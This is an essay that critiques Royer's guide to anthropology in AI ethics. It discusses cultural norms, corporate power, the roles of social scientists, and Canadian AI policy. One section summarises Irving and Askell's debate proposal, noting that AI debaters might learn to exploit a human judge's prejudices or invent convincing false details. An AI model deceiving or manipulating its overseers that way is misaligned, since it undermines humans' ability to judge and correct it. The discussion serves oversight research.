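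Royer wants anthropologists to help AI develop "according to local norms and values". That standard could excuse injustice where local norms are unjust. In Saudi Arabia, for example, a government app texted a woman's male guardian when she left the country. The app worked as intended and suited the law of the time, but Saudi women denounced it on Twitter, so Saudis disagreed about the values it served.

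Hagerty and Rubinov say in *Global AI Ethics* that not all systems of values are equally good, and that people can share a culture without agreeing. A fieldworker who talks to the women as well as the ministry can report the disagreement, which makes it harder for officials to pass off their own view as the nation's. But she cannot settle who is right by observation alone, because that also requires a moral standard. Royer evidently has one, since she calls the app "oppressive", but she never sets it out.

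Royer is less clear about China. Early in the guide she says that Beijing's social ranking system can take away citizens' rights. Later she complains that Western media have demonised it, and notes that the United States also has blacklists and mass surveillance. Anthropologists can usefully correct exaggerated reports, but American surveillance does not make China's more acceptable.

An engineer who tries to respect a culture may still reduce it to a list of traits. Royer warns against this and against treating culture as the source of every difference between people. Hagerty and Rubinov give the example of a doctor in California and a Mexican immigrant who kept missing his son's HIV appointments. The doctor asked an anthropologist which cultural beliefs were to blame. The anthropologist found that the father was a low-paid bus driver who could not afford to miss work.

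The same mistake is easy to make with statistics. Royer cites a survey in which 87 per cent of Germans but only 29 per cent of Americans favoured strict privacy laws. A company that gave every German strict settings and every American loose ones would ignore the wishes of more than a quarter of Americans. It would do better to let each user choose.

Some rules have to apply to everyone, and for these Royer hopes for an overlapping consensus, in which countries accept the same norm for different reasons. One government might limit facial recognition to protect individual liberty and another to preserve public trust. She would seek agreement where cooperation is essential, as with weapons, and accept different approaches elsewhere. This avoids a long argument about whose philosophy is correct, but it doesn't give a government a reason to accept a rule that would reduce its power. Royer's precedent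 is a treaty banning nuclear weapons. If she means the one adopted in 2017, the states that had nuclear weapons did not join it.

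## Who should decide, and what role social scientists would have

Technology companies, like governments, resist rules that would reduce their power. Royer's fourth premise is that these companies should not settle the ethics of AI by themselves, because they profit from some practices that ethical rules might forbid. The premise is sound, but it is a much better argument for outside scrutiny of the companies than for employing social scientists inside them.

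### Why Royer distrusts the companies

Royer's most persuasive reason for not letting technology companies decide alone is their business model. Facebook grew rich by leasing advertisers access to its users, and Royer says that technology companies spend their lobbying budgets opposing privacy measures and rules for online advertising. YouTube's software promotes videos that hold people's attention, which has helped make far-right personalities popular. An executive may sincerely want to protect users, but every serious way of doing so would cost the company money, so it would be unwise to let that executive define privacy alone.

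Royer's evidence about staff is weaker. Her figures, from Katy Cook's book *The Psychology of Silicon Valley*, date from 2020 or earlier. People of White and Asian descent filled 87 per cent of roles at Google, 89 per cent at Facebook and 90 per cent at Microsoft. (Royer's wording suggests that these figures cover Asian staff alone, but she presumably means both groups together.) Men held about 80 per cent of the engineering jobs. Engineers with similar backgrounds may well overlook the same problems, but a more representative staff would still work for the same shareholders. If unrepresentative staff are a reason to distrust a company, the anthropologists who advise it should be judged by the same standard.

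Royer also accuses the industry's leaders of hypocrisy for professing progressive values while their companies avoid tax and ignore the homelessness around their offices. This is a reason to discount their public statements, but it has little bearing on who should define fairness for a lending program.

Royer thinks the companies lack transparency and awareness and belong to an economic system that puts profit first, but she refuses to call them "bad" in themselves. As evidence that the industry's recruits know little about ethics, she cites a survey by the software firm Anaconda in which only 18 per cent of 2,360 data science students were learning about it.

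This diagnosis is fairer than blaming villains, but it raises a problem for Royer's conclusion. Companies that only lacked awareness could hire people who had it, but if the problem is the pursuit of profit, any anthropologist they hire will have to serve that pursuit too. One of Royer's own examples is Grant McCracken, a cultural anthropologist who noticed that Netflix's customers liked to watch one episode after another. In response, Netflix redesigned its service to encourage the habit.

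Royer puts more trust in law. She says Germany's strict standards on hate speech led to a 100 per cent increase in the amount Facebook removed, although that figure does not show how many of the removals were justified. But governments can also decide badly, and taking a decision away from a company doesn't ensure that the public gets to make it. Royer reports that Zimbabwe's government agreed, without consulting the public, to send data on millions of faces to the Chinese company CloudWalk, which wanted to train its facial recognition on darker skin.

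### Four possible roles

Royer's conclusion could put social scientists in at least four positions, which would look quite different at the bank in the loan example.

| Role | What the social scientist would do at the bank | What Royer offers in support |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Tell the engineers how clerks and borrowers are likely to respond to the scores | She expects anthropology to provide "guidance and insight" |
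| Member of the design team | Work on the program from the start and object before the launch | She wants computer scientists and social scientists to work together |
| Independent critic | Study the bank from outside and publish the results | She calls the role of social scientists in monitoring AI "essential" |
| Participant in public rule-making | Help to set limits that apply to every bank | She says anthropology can contribute to principles and regulations |

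Royer's case is strongest for social scientists as independent critics, because most of her examples come from researchers who studied a system they had not built and could not change. She also gives some support for having them as advisers, since a designer who had known what the nurses thought of the urinary-infection kiosk could have changed it. Her case is weakest for giving them a vote in public rule-making. She leaves social scientists off her list of those who should decide what algorithms do, so she seems to want them to inform the decision rather than make it.

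A critic needs access, which took Seaver years to get. Outside audits might provide it sooner. In a paper that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised in its April 2021 report, Shea Brown, Jovana Davidovic and Ali Hasan propose that auditors examine both the algorithm and the setting in which people use it. They give the example of a tool that predicts loan risk, which can do harm through the way a loan officer uses it. An anthropologist could do that part of the audit, but somebody would have to pay her, give her the right to enter the bank, and prevent the bank from replacing her with a less critical auditor.

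In the guide, Royer proposes no budget and no method for appointing social scientists, and she does not say whether engineers would have to respond to their objections.

### Other arguments for social science in AI

In February 2019, the year before the guide came out, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI made a more specific request in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They start from a common way of training AI, in which people say which of two answers or actions is better and a program learns to predict their judgements. People make mistakes when they are biased, ignorant of the subject or short of time, and a system that learns from those mistakes may give answers that sound right but are wrong.

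Irving and Askell hope to improve these judgements through debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. If the truth is easier to defend than a lie, the judge could reach correct answers she would not have found alone. But if she is prejudiced, the debaters may learn to exploit her prejudice. Researchers need to study judges to learn which will happen. Because the AI systems of 2019 could not yet debate in ordinary language, Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people play the debaters as well as the judge.

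In one prototype, two debaters look at a photograph and argue about whether it shows a cat or a dog. The judge cannot see the photograph, but each debater may reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest debater won most of the informal games. Irving and Askell did not trust this result, because a judge could also catch a human liar by demanding many details quickly, but an AI system might invent them without hesitating.

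They also tried a debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science. The lay judge chose the dishonest expert because she had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never found out what she was thinking. In a second debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout. The experts' knowledge was of little use until they learned how the judge understood the problem, a lesson a fieldworker would find familiar.

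OpenAI announced the paper in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), which included a plan to hire social scientists to work on these experiments full time. That is a firmer commitment than anything in Royer's guide, but to a different kind of social scientist. Irving and Askell want people who can design rigorous experiments. They list experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology among the useful fields, but do not mention anthropology. Language models can now play the debaters, but someone still has to test how good the judges are.

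Their reasons also differ from Royer's. Irving and Askell treat people mainly as a source of data about values, and ask how to make that data more accurate. They mostly discuss one person's values, because they consider even that problem hard. Where groups disagree, they suggest that an AI system can ask people to deliberate further, or do nothing, which is "hopefully safe". But for someone who has applied for a loan, doing nothing amounts to a refusal. Royer is most concerned with cases like this, where people's interests conflict and some have more power than others.

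Mona Sloane and Emanuel Moss (2019), in *AI's social sciences deficit*, are closer to Royer. They observe that technologists increasingly turn to social scientists for help with ethics, safety or alignment with human values, and argue that technologists should use the full range of the social sciences. Their criticism of adopting only the quantitative methods applies fairly well to Irving and Askell's paper, which they cite. An experiment with judges and debaters can measure how often people choose the honest answer, but it won't show that nurses regard a machine as a detour unless somebody has thought to ask. Sloane and Moss tell engineers to enlist people from other disciplines, and Royer is writing for those people.

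*Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (Davies, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed plan of the three. Foundation models are large models trained on web data, including those behind today's chatbots. Under the plan, social scientists would study how a model might strengthen or weaken existing inequalities and predict what will happen when a company releases it for a particular use. AI researchers would change the model and define the desired behaviour in measurable terms.

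Wikipedia, for example, is part of the training data for nearly all large language models, and only 19 per cent of its biographies are about women. Researchers who have studied this gap know that it also affects how articles describe women and where editors place them, so counting biographies would miss part of it. A team that knew this research could collect other data or correct the model during training. This shows that social science can be useful. To show that it is "necessary", Davies and colleagues would have to compare teams with and without social scientists, which they do not do.

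They also make an argument about competition that Royer does not. Suppose one company sells a biased model to fifty others, each of which builds a product on it. Every buyer would like the bias gone, but a buyer that pays to remove it will have higher costs than rivals that don't. It makes sense for the original developer to remove the bias once for all of them. This is a good reason to involve social scientists early, at the company that trains the model. But the original developers also compete with one another, so it may take a law to get them all to accept the expense.

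Davies and colleagues admit that interdisciplinary research is slow and expensive and can blur a project's focus, and they ask for studies of whether its benefits justify these drawbacks. They also address practical matters that Royer omits. Universities often give social scientists little credit for conference papers, the main way of publishing in AI. Davies and colleagues suggest that conferences should let social scientists present work that they can later submit to a journal, and that universities should reward joint research in promotion decisions.

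AI companies have started to use some of these methods on themselves. Anthropic (2025), in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, held 53 in-depth interviews and examined records of how staff used its coding tool. The researchers found that staff were both hopeful and concerned about a radical change in their work. They share Royer's interest in the people who build AI, and the usage records are a partial check on what those people say about themselves. Still, employees may be careful about what they tell their employer, and a study of how engineers feel about their work gives nobody outside the company any influence over what those engineers build.

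### The Canadian letter

Canadian scholars have recently asked for more specific powers than Royer did. On 4 June 2026 the federal government released a national AI strategy, "AI for All". Within days a critic drafted an open letter from the humanities and social sciences, and on 12 June set out the letter's demands in a public petition, *AI for All?*. The critic complains that the government has favoured the commercial and consulting sectors.

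Under the letter's proposals, these scholars would have guaranteed seats on every federal advisory body on AI, and each body's membership and minutes would be public. Independent researchers would study how AI affects workers, families and students, and report to Parliament each year. The government would have to assess the social effects of an AI system before spending public money on it. Critical research on AI in the humanities and social sciences would receive equal funding, and literacy courses would teach citizens to question AI as well as operate it. Communities affected by AI would be able to change the outcome of a consultation.

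These demands supply much of what the guide lacks. Outsiders may be suspicious of them, since the scholars asking for seats and research money would receive both. The drafter calls the letter "a statement of competence" and says that sociologists and anthropologists have the methods to find out who gains from AI, who loses work and whom it places under surveillance. That is a good argument for funding the impact studies but a weaker one for funding parity, because the right amount of research depends on what else the money could buy.

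Other scholars were more pleased with the strategy. In *Federation's response to Canada's new National AI Strategy* (2026), the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences welcomed the strategy's emphasis on trust, its promise to track the social effects of AI, and its 50 million dollars for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It still wanted funding aimed at its own disciplines.

In October 2026 Canada's prime minister launched a national council to advise on the strategy. AI by All's *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society* examined the announced members and concluded that knowledge of social policy, and of how inequality becomes entrenched, was "not yet at the table". It also counted academia among the well-represented sectors. Appointing a sociology professor would not meet its main request, which was for seats for Indigenous peoples, disabled people, workers and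 other groups who live with the effects of AI.

### Whom would social scientists represent?

Anthropologists are unelected, and one who has spent a year with thirty people has no obvious right to speak for a country. This objection, like those about power and speed, applies to any proposal for more social science in AI, not specifically to Royer's.

A company can learn what the public thinks by surveying it directly, on a scale that fieldworkers could not match. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. Job losses caused by AI were the most common fear in every state, and 64 per cent of respondents shared it.

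Royer has a good reply, because she does not ask social scientists to speak for anyone. A fieldworker can report what a survey would miss, such as a fear that no question covered, and leave the decision to people who answer to voters. The company that runs a survey chooses the questions, which is a reason to involve other researchers too. Royer also says the people with the most to lose from AI are often well aware of the inequalities they face, so they may not need an academic to speak for them. She mentions First Nations who claim the right to govern data about their people. Scholars such as Tahu Kukutai and John Taylor have written about that claim, but its authority comes from the nations.

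This reply works for advisers and critics, but a social scientist with a binding vote on a public rule would need to be appointed by someone the public can remove. The Canadian letter mostly avoids the problem by asking for seats on advisory bodies. Publishing the minutes of those bodies would let citizens see what the social scientists recommended.

### Knowledge without power

Facebook and Instagram once had the kind of teams Royer wants. According to Davies and colleagues, social scientists and machine learning experts there studied how recommendations affected teenagers' mental health. The software promoted whatever held users' attention, and they found that simple changes to it could reduce the harm. The changes also reduced advertising revenue. The company closed the teams and never adopted the changes at scale.

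Davies and colleagues tell the story to show that such research is worth doing and acting on. It shows at least as well that research inside a company is not enough. The teams had the relevant expertise, access to the software and a partial solution, but they were overruled because the solution cost money. (Davies and colleagues acknowledge that there is only limited evidence that social media causes the disorders associated with it in teenagers.) The case strongly supports Royer's distrust of the companies and counts against any plan that relies on their goodwill.

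Royer had moved towards this view by 2021, when she summarised *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The paper, by Alan Chan, Chinasa Okolo, Zachary Terner and Angelina Wang, is about efforts to include people from poorer countries in AI. At two of the largest machine learning conferences, none of the ten countries that published most were in Latin America, Africa or Southeast Asia, and eight of the ten leading institutions were American. Companies have opened laboratories in a few poorer countries but often recruit the directors from elsewhere. The local people who label data work far from the offices where decisions are made.

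Chan and colleagues borrow the term "participant washing" for projects that gain moral credit merely because someone took part. Royer agrees that institutions can treat representation as quotas to fill, and she concludes that real inclusion requires redistributing power. She does not apply this to social scientists, but she could, since a company might hire an anthropologist and mention her in its annual report but ignore her work.

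Canadian campaigners had the same worry about public consultation. Citizen Lab (2025), a research group, reported that its members had signed a letter rejecting the government's consultation on AI strategy. The signatories called the consultation a "facade for manufacturing consent" and planned their own. The June 2026 letter's demand that communities be able to alter outcomes is an attempt to prevent another such consultation.

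Giving social scientists a veto would again raise the question of whom they represent. More modest powers would have helped at Facebook. With a contractual right to publish, the researchers could have told users and legislators about the solution while the company was deciding whether to adopt it. A regulator could also require a company to explain in writing why it rejected a change its own staff thought would protect children. Both powers would make social scientists harder to ignore without letting them decide what the public should want.

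### Slow fieldwork and fast software

Xinyuan Wang, whose work Royer cites, spent fifteen months studying how migrant workers in Chinese factories used social media. An AI company may release several models in that time, so even an excellent study of that length could describe software the company had already replaced. If the company delayed a safer version to wait for the study, the delay would also do harm.

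Royer notes that researchers increasingly use rapid ethnography, a short, tightly focused form of fieldwork, to evaluate health technology. She does not say how long it takes or how much it misses, but Ackerman's study of the kiosk took only 20 hours of observation, plus interviews. A hospital could fit a study of that length into the weeks before a launch. It would probably be too short to find a problem that arises only on night shifts, or to earn the trust of staff who are afraid to criticise their managers.

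AI can speed up some of social scientists' work. Anthropic's *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025) describes a tool that the company tested on 1,250 professionals to learn how they felt about working with AI. In *Field Theory*, Nelson (2026) argues that such capabilities may transform or upend social research. But an automated interviewer collects only what people say, so a company that replaced fieldwork with a thousand quick interviews would no longer see what people do.

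The objection also depends on everything changing as fast as the software. A hospital may install a new program every year while its nurses keep the same shifts, workload and relations with the doctors. An ethnographer who already knows the department would not have to start again for each product. She could read the next one's specification and tell the manager which nurse would end up doing the extra work.
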